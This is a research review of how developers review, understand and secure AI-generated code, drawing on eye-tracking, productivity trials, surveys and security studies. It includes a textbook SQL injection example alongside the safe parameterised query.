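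Participants spent longer on passages labelled as AI-generated. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that normally took about 15, and about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, to a more complicated 25-line passage. It made almost no difference for short, simple passages. It also had no clear effect on the length of participants' eye jumps. Khojah and colleagues estimated that effect at 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.10. Many participants said in interviews that they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only looked at it for longer.

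That conclusion assumes that jump length measures thoroughness. A reviewer may move through code in the same steps but think harder at each one, which would increase fixation time but not jump length. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more faults. They planted faults in all four files in their own experiment but did not score whether participants found them, so it doesn't show whether the extra seconds helped. Tang and colleagues did score repairs, and their informed participants both looked longer and fixed more. In both experiments, people paid more attention when they knew code was from an AI. Only Tang and colleagues' experiment, with students, gives some evidence that the extra attention helped.

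In interviews, participants described spending the extra attention in different ways. Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same standards to all the code. The other 12 looked for different problems, depending on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager expected humans to make more logical errors and said the labelled code would not get much attention unless there was time to spare. Fourteen participants used the prompt in the comment, some to check the code against it and others to help them understand the code. Reviewers of real pull requests often have neither a prompt nor a label.

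### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The study followed 16 developers through real work on open-source projects that they had helped to maintain for five years on average, unlike experiments that give people unfamiliar code for minutes at a time. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, mostly bug fixes and new features of up to two hours. For each task, METR decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor with models from the first half of 2025, often as a chat tool or coding agent.

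The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20 per cent. If experienced developers can misjudge the direction of such a large effect on their own work, the GitHub survey's correlation between acceptance rate and feeling productive is poor evidence that accepting suggestions saves time.

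The developers accepted less than 44 per cent of the code Cursor generated. This figure covers 13 of the 16 developers, because the other three used their own subscriptions. Becker and colleagues call it a share of "generations", but the data they collected from Cursor were the number of lines it suggested and the number the developers accepted. Because the figure is a share of lines and includes code from chats and agents as well as completions, it does not show a rise from the 34 per cent in the Copilot study. When developers rejected code, they either tried another prompt or gave up and restored their files. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and writing the change by hand.

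Seventy-five per cent of these developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. All the developers said they had to modify it, and 56 per cent said they often had to make major changes to clean it up. But they may have accepted code in order to work on it, as the Copilot users did. One developer said they spent a lot of effort simplifying AI code after accepting it.

Becker and colleagues also had recordings of the developers' screens, and team members labelled the activity in them at intervals of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output (about 11 minutes of a two-hour task) and another 4 per cent waiting for it.

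The 9 per cent is well below the 22.4 per cent in the Copilot study, but the two shares are not directly comparable. A two-hour task on a large project includes much besides writing code, such as looking up information and managing files, and developers did not use AI in about a sixth of the recordings where they were allowed to. Both teams also had a separate category for testing and debugging, so time spent checking AI code by running it would not have counted towards the 9 per cent. Neither figure covers all the time developers spent making sure the code worked.

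It is harder to say whether 9 per cent fits the claim of reading every line. Eleven minutes could be plenty for a short change, but when developers could use AI, they produced 47 per cent more lines of code per hour they expected the task to take. The labels show when a developer was reviewing but not which lines they read, so Becker and colleagues can't confirm the 75 per cent figure. In any case, the participants were an unusually careful group. Unlike the people in the shop, they knew the projects extremely well, were working under those projects' strict standards, and expected another developer to review most of their pull requests.

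### The 2026 update

Both the models and the developers' habits have changed since that trial. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. Unlike in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took less time with AI. Returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New developers took an estimated 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include no effect, so neither estimate alone shows that AI saved time.

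METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably put off others. Since the missing people and tasks are likely to be those that benefit most from AI, METR believes the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates.

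The update covers speed but not acceptance or checking, so the 44 per cent figure still describes the tools of early 2025. It does show why checking has become harder to time. Developers using coding agents often worked on an unrelated task while the agent was busy and could not easily say how long each task had taken. The Copilot study assigns each stretch of a recording to one activity, so its method would have the same trouble with a person supervising several agents. The share of agents' pull requests that projects merge is a separate measure, and it depends on people other than the developer who wrote the prompt.

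### What developers say about checking

Surveys reach many more people than any of these studies, but they record what people say they do, and the companies that pay for them often sell products meant to fix the problems they find. Sonar, which sells code review tools, published one in January 2026. According to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, 96 per cent of the developers said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it.

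According to ITPro's headline, nearly half of developers do not check AI code. If fewer than half review it before committing, however, more than half do not. The headline also gives the extra effort of reviewing AI code as the reason, whereas the article reports that 38 per cent of respondents said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code. Those respondents may still review it. Even when a developer skips the review before committing, a colleague may read the code later in a pull request.

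ITPro also cites a 2025 survey by Cloudsmith, which sells a service for storing and distributing software packages. In that survey, 67 per cent of developers who used AI said they actively reviewed the code before deployment, when it goes into use. Some of the gap between 67 per cent and fewer than half may come from people who commit code first and check it afterwards, much as the Copilot users accepted suggestions before checking them. The two companies also surveyed different people and worded their questions differently, so the gap is not evidence that checking declined between the surveys.

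Sonar calls the unchecked code "verification debt", a term borrowed from Werner Vogels, chief technology officer for Amazon's cloud business. Mozannar and colleagues had already used a similar metaphor for suggestions that programmers accept and mean to check later. In their study, programmers often checked within seconds, and more than half the time they did so immediately. Once the code is in the project's history, nothing prompts developers to go back to it unless something breaks.

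Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* covers a June 2026 New Relic survey in which managers answered questions about their teams. Most said their teams often ship AI-generated code to production without checking it line by line. The managers also rated AI code higher in quality than their own people's code, praising its clean structure and consistent style, which Tang and colleagues' participants also liked in code that contained bugs. New Relic sells software that monitors running programs, and nearly all the managers considered such monitoring essential for AI-generated code. New Relic's business doesn't make the answers false, but it gives the company more reason to ask about failures in use than about flaws that reviewers caught beforehand. Managers also may not know how closely each developer reads the code.

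Checking code "line by line" is also a demanding standard. Some of the experienced reviewers in Gonçalves and colleagues' study deliberately covered only part of a change that a human colleague had written, so they too would have had to say that they did not check every line. Without the same question about human-written code, New Relic's result does not show how much of the skipped reading is due to AI.

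*Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article from November 2026, reports on another survey, which found that verification "has not kept pace with that shift". The near-universal share of teams measures only how widely they use AI, since it includes teams that read every line before release as well as teams that read none.

Surveys may overstate or understate how often developers check AI code. The professionals in the eye-tracking study said they reviewed AI code more thoroughly, but by one measure they had not. Acar and colleagues' participants said they had thought about security far more often than they had mentioned it while working. If people tend to overstate their care, fewer developers review AI code before committing it than Sonar's survey suggests. However, developers might not count reading a short, familiar suggestion for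 three seconds as a review, and Sonar's question would then miss the kind of checking that the Copilot study recorded most often.

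## How well do developers understand the AI-generated code they accept?

Researchers test how well developers understand code because neither the time developers spend checking it nor their own account of it shows this. They have people finish a program with or without an assistant, then test them on it without the assistant. Some researchers plant errors in the code and time how long participants take to find them. Others ask questions about the code or have participants change it.

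### Finding planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, university staff and professional developers three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task by hand, solved another with a chat tool, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which condition, so an easy task could not favour one condition. Because everyone went through all three conditions (a crossover design), the differences between conditions cannot come from one group being more able than another.

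Participants believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to study their code more closely than usual. Both of their programs had to pass the researchers' tests. An experimenter then put four errors into each program, such as a plus changed to a minus, a reversed condition or a count that was off by one. For the task they had only read about, participants received a ready-made solution with five errors. They searched all three programs for the errors without AI or any other help.

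| | Code they wrote by hand | Code they produced with the chat tool | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Correct code wrongly marked, as a share of all marks | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. Oertel and colleagues write at one point that participants took "268% longer" with self-written code than with unseen code, but their figures show that an error took about 2.7 times as long to find in unseen code.

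The 35 participants knew code they had generated with AI slightly less well than code they had written by hand. They found 124 of 140 errors in the hand-written code and 112 of 140 in the generated code, and the difference in time was only just statistically significant. The gap between generated and unseen code was much clearer. Participants had written the prompts, judged the answers and got the generated code through the tests, and they knew it far better than a stranger's code.

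Some of the advantage of hand-written code came from memory. Participants said they had found 59.3 per cent of the errors in hand-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3 per cent in generated code. Oertel and colleagues concede that their test may partly measure recall. Five participants also said that their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for errors.

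The chat tool still saved time overall. It cut the average time for writing a program from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, while searching for errors took only 30 seconds longer. On these averages, a developer would have to search the same code about 20 times to lose the time saved. But she would also miss more errors. Participants overlooked an average of 0.8 errors per generated program, compared with about 0.46 per hand-written one, and a single error in the shop's password reset could take far more than ten minutes to deal with.

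Participants do not seem to have spent the saved time on checking. In the screen recordings, Oertel and colleagues found no obvious difference in how people verified generated and hand-written programs. Ten of the 33 participants interviewed said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

Before searching for errors, participants also rated their understanding of both programs from 1 to 5. Eighteen of the 33 gave both the same rating, 12 rated their hand-written code higher, and three rated the generated code higher. The ratings had some value, since people who rated their understanding higher found errors faster. All 33 later agreed that they generally understand generated code less well, but the researchers had already told them the purpose of the study, which may have influenced their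 answers.

Participants who kept more of the generated lines, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find errors. Those who did both performed especially badly.

The tasks were small, with one method each, and participants searched for errors later in the same session. The assistant was also weak by 2026 standards. It used a fairly small model on the researchers' own hardware, and in ten trials it never solved the grade task from the description alone. Participants therefore had to correct its work, which may have taught them something about the code. A stronger model would leave less to correct, but Oertel and colleagues point out that its code might also be closer to what developers expect and so easier to understand. They did not test coding agents, which do even more of the work.

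### Building a website with an agent

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a website with a variant of noughts and crosses on a board of 25 squares. Half used a coding agent that edited their files, explained its edits and showed them as diffs. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their files and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write the code themselves or adapt the examples.

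The agent group built more complete games in less time. Every student then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could no longer open. A language model had written the questions, and the researchers had not told the students to expect them.

Some questions showed students two pieces of code that did the same thing and asked which one was in their program. The chatbot group chose correctly 96 per cent of the time and the agent group 59 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The chatbot group also did better on questions about what a piece of their code was for (86 against 63 per cent) and on picking out names that appeared in their code (79 against 70 per cent). The groups scored almost the same, 75 and 74 per cent, on questions about how the website would behave if a particular piece of code changed.

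Recognising one's own lines is partly a matter of memory, and a working developer can always open the file. It is more worrying that many agent users could not tell what a piece of their code was for. But predicting the effect of a change is also central to understanding a program, and using the agent did not measurably reduce that ability. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

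The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their games, with only the limited chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, which Balepur and colleagues explain by two effects that cancelled each other out. Agent users started from better code, which made it easier to extend, but they understood it less, which made it harder. Among students whose first versions were equally complete, the agent users did worse. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the randomly assigned groups, because a student who completes the game with little help is probably a strong programmer, and the researchers adjusted for programming skill only through a short quiz on web programming.

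Among students who used the agent, those who did badly on that quiz handed in games as good as those of students who did well. The quiz still predicted how well they understood their code. A teacher or manager who looked only at the finished program would therefore be less able to tell who could repair it.

The seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62 per cent for the six who accepted edits by sending the next prompt. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the background quiz, so careful review may not explain their higher scores. They still scored below the chatbot group, which averaged about 84 per cent. In this experiment, reviewing diffs did not give students as much understanding as writing the code.

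Most agent users knew that they understood less and wanted an agent next time anyway. One said, "I didn't have to think at all."

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied the skills developers need to understand new programs, rather than their understanding of a particular one. In a randomised trial, 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two features using Trio, an unfamiliar library for programs that handle several operations at once. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to produce the correct code at any time. All the engineers knew that a quiz would follow, and they took it without AI.

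The group with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and the group without it scored 67 per cent. The gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the second group's score, though Anthropic, which ran the trial and sells coding assistants, describes it as "17% lower". The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The assistant saved only about two minutes, which could easily be chance. The saving was small partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

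Anthropic's researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
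| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. On these figures, the AI group's lower average comes entirely from people who let the assistant do most of the work. But participants chose how to work, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more skilled. Anthropic does not claim that the ways of working caused the scores. The 86 per cent figure comes from only two people.

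Participants without the assistant ran into more errors, including errors involving the concepts that the quiz covered. Anthropic suspects that resolving these errors on their own taught them to debug. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study gave a similar explanation, crediting their own mistakes.

### Why some studies find little difference

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added two features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application, one without Copilot and one with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but their scores on questions about the application did not change significantly. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a study of 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension between those working with and without AI, according to a summary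 by Oertel and colleagues.

With only 15 and 21 participants, both studies could easily have missed a difference the size of the one Oertel and colleagues found between hand-written and generated code, which was only just detectable with 35 people. In Qiao and colleagues' study, everyone worked without Copilot first, so by the second round they had already spent up to half an hour in the same application and should have known it better. If their scores stayed level, this practice may have hidden a loss of understanding from using Copilot.

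The studies also tested people on different kinds of code. Qiao and colleagues asked about a large application that someone else had written, whether or not participants used Copilot. Balepur and colleagues asked about code that one group had typed and the other had mostly accepted. People who write code themselves have the greatest advantage on questions about that code, but may have little advantage in understanding the thousands of lines around it.

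An average can also hide opposite effects. In Alakmeh and colleagues' study, developers who let the AI steer them did well as long as they had it, but struggled with comprehension and with applying what they had learned to new tasks. Qiao and colleagues found that participants with better comprehension went back to view code after writing it 4.7 times as often as the others. Whether a study finds an average loss therefore probably depends on what share of participants engage with the code rather than simply accept it. None of these studies assigned people to one way of working or the other, so they are not evidence that telling careless users to look again would raise their comprehension to the level of careful users.

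### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the understanding that a developer skips when accepting code and has to build later. The term adapts the older metaphor of technical debt, which goes back to 1992, when Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to a loan because a team ships sooner but is later slowed down by the code's poor quality. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term "comprehension debt" to Jason Gorman, who argued that it builds up when teams produce code faster than they can understand it. Tools that scan for technical debt cannot find comprehension debt, because it exists in what people do not know, and the code itself may be tidy and pass every test.

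Authors use this term and its close relative, cognitive debt, in several ways. Ahmad means the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain it. For Oertel and colleagues, a person has a debt if they do not understand the system well enough for a particular task. By this definition, a new employee has a debt on the first day, even if humans wrote all the code. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses cognitive debt for the erosion of a team's shared understanding. Other researchers use it for a decline in a person's own skills or mental engagement, which is closer to what Shen and Tamkin measured.

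The definitions also differ on whether developers have to be aware of what they don't understand. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, reserve the term for understanding that teams knowingly put off. The shop's developer has this kind of debt if she accepts the reset function and makes a note to study it later. The definition leaves out gaps she doesn't know about, such as when she believes she understands the function but has never thought about the Host header, and so has no reason to go back and study it.

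Ahmad studied how the debt arises among 207 undergraduates in Sweden, who built apps in teams over eight weeks and could use AI freely. The students wrote 621 ungraded diary entries. Many pasted a layout file into ChatGPT, described the change they wanted and used whatever came back. Others got code from a tool that could not see their project, and had to adapt it without understanding it well. Some relied on AI so much that they stopped reading documentation or working through errors themselves. Others could not spot wrong answers because they lacked the knowledge they had gone to the AI for.

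The code often had to change later in the project, and the students then discovered what they did not know. One recalled having "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax" when they wanted to change the code. Another student avoided comprehension debt by rewriting AI code and making sure they understood it before using it. Ahmad did not count how many students followed each pattern or test what they understood. The diaries show how comprehension debt can arise among beginners, but not how common it is or how much difficulty it causes.

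Professionals who build coding agents report the same problem on a larger scale. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 of them, mostly at large technology companies, between February and May 2026 and then surveyed 80 others. One interviewee said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and could now reach 10,000 or 20,000: "There is really no way to read it. People have started to give up." Interviewees also complained that agents make code harder to read by adding new conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them, and by leaving old code in place, so a reader has to understand both the old and new versions.

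Some teams accepted the debt deliberately because the code worked and deadlines were close. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one interviewee said, adding that they had no choice but to keep moving. Another said they later wanted to reorganise such code but had no way to begin. These are recollections from people who build and sell agents, most of whom also said agents had made their work faster. They have little obvious reason to exaggerate this problem, but the interviews cannot show how often such code later causes failures.

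### Can developers build the understanding later, with the AI's help?

Putting off understanding can be reasonable. Many programs never change, and studying code that nobody will touch again wastes time. If the code does need to change, the developer can ask an assistant to explain it, which may be quicker than reading it all at the start. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, putting off understanding added half a minute of work and saved ten minutes. The two participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial who generated code first and then asked about it got the highest scores, and some of Ahmad's students used ChatGPT to explain what they had not understood.

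Asking an AI for help later does not always produce understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who had the assistant debug or check their code were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz. They asked it to solve the problem rather than explain it. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest comprehension scores, at 64 per cent. (Balepur and colleagues write that students who copied the task into their prompts scored lowest, but their own figures put those students at 65 per cent.) Students may have asked for explanations because they were already lost, so this does not show that explanations are useless, but even then the explanations did not make up for what those students had missed.

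An assistant can also explain only what the code and the documents around it contain. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said they sometimes had to ask a colleague why code was written a certain way, because nobody had recorded the reason. For the shop's reset function, an assistant can report that tokens expire after an hour. If the developer never chose that limit, she had no reason for it, and a plausible explanation from the assistant might hide this from her.

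Some developers don't try to understand the code when it has a bug. They have the agent find and fix the cause, then run tests to see whether anything else broke. Of the 12 practices in Lyu and colleagues' survey, this one was rated lowest, with 53.9 per cent of respondents calling it effective. One interviewee preferred to keep the specification and tests and have AI rewrite the code whenever it needs to change. More respondents (67.1 per cent) called this effective, but somebody then has to understand the specification and tests instead. Both ratings are opinions, and Lyu and colleagues did not measure how the repairs turned out.

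None of the experiments described here tests the reply directly. They measured what people understood within minutes or hours of accepting the code, without an assistant that could read it. A supporter of later understanding could fairly object that developers at work will have one. A better test would bring people back after several months to repair code they had either written or accepted, with the help of a capable assistant. The gap might be smaller than on the first day, because people also forget code they wrote, and much of the advantage in Oertel and colleagues' study came from memory. It might also be larger, because a real system grows in the meantime and the developer may have accepted most of the code around the fault without understanding it either.

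## Do security flaws get past the developers who accept the code?

Oertel and colleagues' participants knew that every program they searched contained errors, but developers at work have no such warning when they accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw.

Researchers have measured both how often a model's raw output contains security flaws and how often flaws remain in code that a person has accepted. Accepted code will be safer than raw output if developers reject or repair the flawed suggestions, and about equally unsafe if they accept whatever runs. It could be less safe, because developers also add flaws of their own.

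### A flaw that passes the tests

The shop's reset function begins by looking up the customer's email address. An assistant might write this line of JavaScript for it:

```
db.query("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

The line builds a command in SQL, the language most databases use, by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed. For anna@example.com, the database receives the condition `email = 'anna@example.com'` and returns Anna's record. If a visitor instead types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the email address early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The condition becomes `email = '' OR '1'='1'`. Its second half is always true, so the database returns every customer's record. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. With longer inputs, an attacker can sometimes read or change other data.

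The safe version looks much the same:

```
db.query("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?", [email])
```

The safe version sends the command and the address separately, so the database never treats the address as part of the command. Both versions find Anna and return nothing for an unknown address, so the developer's test passes with either. In the diff, each is one tidy line that looks up a customer by email. A tester might notice the difference with an address like o'brien@example.com, because the apostrophe makes the unsafe version fail with an error. A developer who has never heard of SQL injection could mistake that for a minor bug with unusual names.

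### How often is raw output flawed?

Later papers routinely cite a 2021 finding by Pearce and colleagues that about 40 per cent of the programs they collected from GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. They gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios and collected 1,689 programs, as *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) recounts. They built the scenarios around a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses published by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, so every task offered a chance to make a serious mistake. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites another test that ran Copilot on general programming problems and found certain weaknesses in only about 2 per cent of cases. The tests used different scanners, but the gap is probably mainly because general tasks, such as sorting a list, offer few chances to introduce a vulnerability.

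Scanners raise false alarms and also miss real flaws, so a rate based on a scanner can be too high or too low. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes a test on 90 pieces of AI-written code that the researchers had proved vulnerable with a mathematical solver. CodeQL, the scanner behind most of the 40 per cent figure, flagged none of them.

The share of AI-generated code that is insecure has fallen slowly since 2021. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication of the Copilot test, in which insecure suggestions fell from 36.5 to 27.3 per cent. In TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, an executive at Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, reports that models produced secure code in about 55 per cent of tasks. Earlier generations of models scored between 50 and 60 per cent, whatever their size. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, which work through a problem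 before they answer, scored 70 per cent or more, while a GPT-5 version without that step scored 52 per cent.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a result that 45 per cent of samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better. The GPT-5 scores suggest that this is no longer true of every model. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 30 October that progress was slow, with Claude and GPT-6 at the top of the ranking. Veracode has a commercial interest in such findings, although a finding of no progress would serve that interest better.

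Whole programs have more places for a mistake than single functions do. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* reports that in BaxBench, a test in which models write the server side of a website, roughly half of the working programs were still open to attack. That share excludes programs that did not work, which a developer would probably have rejected anyway.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models, on 600 tasks. A scanner reported security problems in its code for about a third of them. The researchers had picked the tasks from those where earlier code had the most problems, so the rate for ordinary requests should be lower.

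The 40 per cent figure comes from a model that developers no longer use, tested on tasks chosen to invite mistakes. The better models of 2025 and 2026 still produce security flaws in roughly a quarter to a third of such tasks. Nobody has a comparable figure for everything that developers ask of these models, and it would depend heavily on how much of the work involves passwords, databases or files from strangers.

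### Human code for comparison

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared functions that people had written for public GitHub projects with versions that three models (ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder) wrote from the short description at the top of each function. The researchers ran the same scanner over both. Out of more than 500,000 samples in all, the models on average produced about 5,000 more vulnerable ones than the human programmers in Python and 18,000 more in Java. The AI code more often contained passwords or keys written into the program, or let outside input into system commands.

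Improta and colleagues extended the comparison to 787,562 pairs of functions and added C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. The result reversed in C, where the human code had more of the most severe findings. AI-generated functions were about half as long as human ones in all three languages.

Two differences would favour the human code in this comparison even if people and models made mistakes equally often at the first attempt. The human functions came from published projects, where colleagues may have reviewed them and users may have reported faults, whereas the AI functions were raw output. The models also saw only a description of each function, while the person who wrote the original knew the rest of the program.

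Another comparison has the opposite bias. Asare and colleagues started from places where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability and asked Copilot to write the same code. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in about a third of cases. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that Copilot is no worse than developers. But the sample included only cases where the human programmer had failed, so Copilot could not have done worse.

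### Trials that compare people with and without an assistant

None of these tests involved a person who could reject the code. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 47 people worked on five programming tasks for up to two hours. Two thirds were undergraduates, and 15 per cent were professionals. Thirty-three participants had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 did not. The assistant sat in a separate panel, and participants could copy its code into their answers. Everyone could search the web, and the instructions described the tasks as security-related. Two of the researchers judged every answer by hand.

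| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

On average across the five tasks, 19 per cent of the answers were secure with the assistant and 31 per cent without it. Not all the other answers were dangerous, since many were incomplete or did not work.

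The database task tested for SQL injection. One participant asked the assistant for a function to add names to the table and copied the query it returned, which was built by joining text together. In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's path began with the right folder name. Such a path can still lead outside that folder, because two dots in a path mean "go up one folder".

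The paper's summary overstates the evidence in describing the code as "significantly less secure". When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and allowed for participants' experience, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). They also write that 36 per cent of people with the assistant left the database open to injection, compared with 7 per cent of those without it. Their table gives 21 per cent for those without it, and with that figure the difference could easily be chance. The control group had only 14 people, so the gap between 7 and 21 per cent is two people.

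On every task, participants with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. On the folder task, people with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more to write secure code, giving it an average of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from people with secure answers.

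Sandoval and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They gave students two weeks to complete a shopping list program in C by writing 11 functions. Half of the 58 who handed in code had a completion tool modelled on Copilot. Three of the researchers spent a total of 66 person-hours reading all the submissions together and marking the security flaws, without knowing which group each submission came from.

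Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the assisted group's flaw rate was more than 10 per cent higher than the other group's, and concluded that it was not. If the unassisted students made 20 serious errors in a given amount of code, for example, the assisted students would have exceeded this limit by making more than 22. Later authors sometimes misreport the result. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites it as a finding that assistants cause "only 10% more security bugs", but 10 per cent was the most that the test allowed for, and the true difference could be zero. Sandoval and colleagues chose the limit because medical trials often use it, and acknowledge that software has no agreed standard.

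They also found that people had written 63 per cent of the flaws in the assisted students' code, and that 36 per cent were in suggestions the students had accepted. One second-year student handed in a suggested function unchanged. It passed the basic tests, but a very long item name would make it write past the end of the memory set aside for the text. This type of flaw ranked first on MITRE's 2022 list of weaknesses. The maximum length was written near the top of the file the student was editing.

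### Why the two trials disagree

The studies' different tasks are the most likely reason for their different results. Perry and colleagues' Python and JavaScript tasks each depended on one piece of security knowledge, such as which encryption library to use or how to pass a value to a database. If the assistant chose badly, a participant who accepted its code failed the whole task. Sandoval and colleagues' students worked in C, where they mostly risked mistakes in handling memory, which people make with or without help. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm from the assistant in their only C task, although one error, storing numbers too large for the space reserved for them, was more common with it. The large comparison by Improta and colleagues fits this explanation, since AI code looked worse in Python and Java and better in C.

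Both groups consisted mainly of students, so the choice of participants does not explain much of the difference between the results. The amount of code people accepted at once may matter more. The students writing C saw short suggestions inside their own file and had two weeks to test them, whereas Perry and colleagues' participants could paste in whole answers and had about 15 minutes for most tasks.

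The two teams also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues counted how many people ended up with a secure answer, and their groups were too small to measure a modest difference reliably. Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws relative to the amount of code and tested only whether an increase exceeded their limit. An assistant that makes C code slightly riskier and database code much riskier would fit both results.

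### Professionals with a newer Copilot

Both trials used models that are now outdated. In 2025 or later, Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 freelance developers two Java tasks, one with Copilot (running OpenAI's GPT-4o) and one without, and told them that security would count. The first task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The second was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission, which requires an authorisation system called OAuth.

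Copilot made the developers much more productive. Everyone finished the first task, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the second, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. No one checked that the name on the server's certificate matched the server. In the OAuth task, no one included a random value to tie each request to the user's session, which would have prevented attackers from forging requests.

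Because everyone failed, the study cannot show whether Copilot makes developers more or less careful. But the number of working but insecure programs doubled with Copilot on the harder task. Acar and colleagues had seen the same pattern among participants limited to Stack Overflow.

The trust manager that accepts any certificate, which Fischer and colleagues found in many Android apps, also appeared here. Two developers wrote such a trust manager without Copilot, and one did with it. Another participant asked Copilot to act as a security expert, but its first answer still contained one, with a note to replace it before real use. The participant asked for a second check, and Copilot corrected it.

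Most developers did not know that their code was insecure. In the connection task, one of the 22 developers who used Copilot said that the solution was insecure, compared with three of the 22 who worked without it. In the OAuth task, two with Copilot and five without it said so. Copilot users were slightly less likely to report a problem, as in Perry and colleagues' trial, but the difference could be due to chance.

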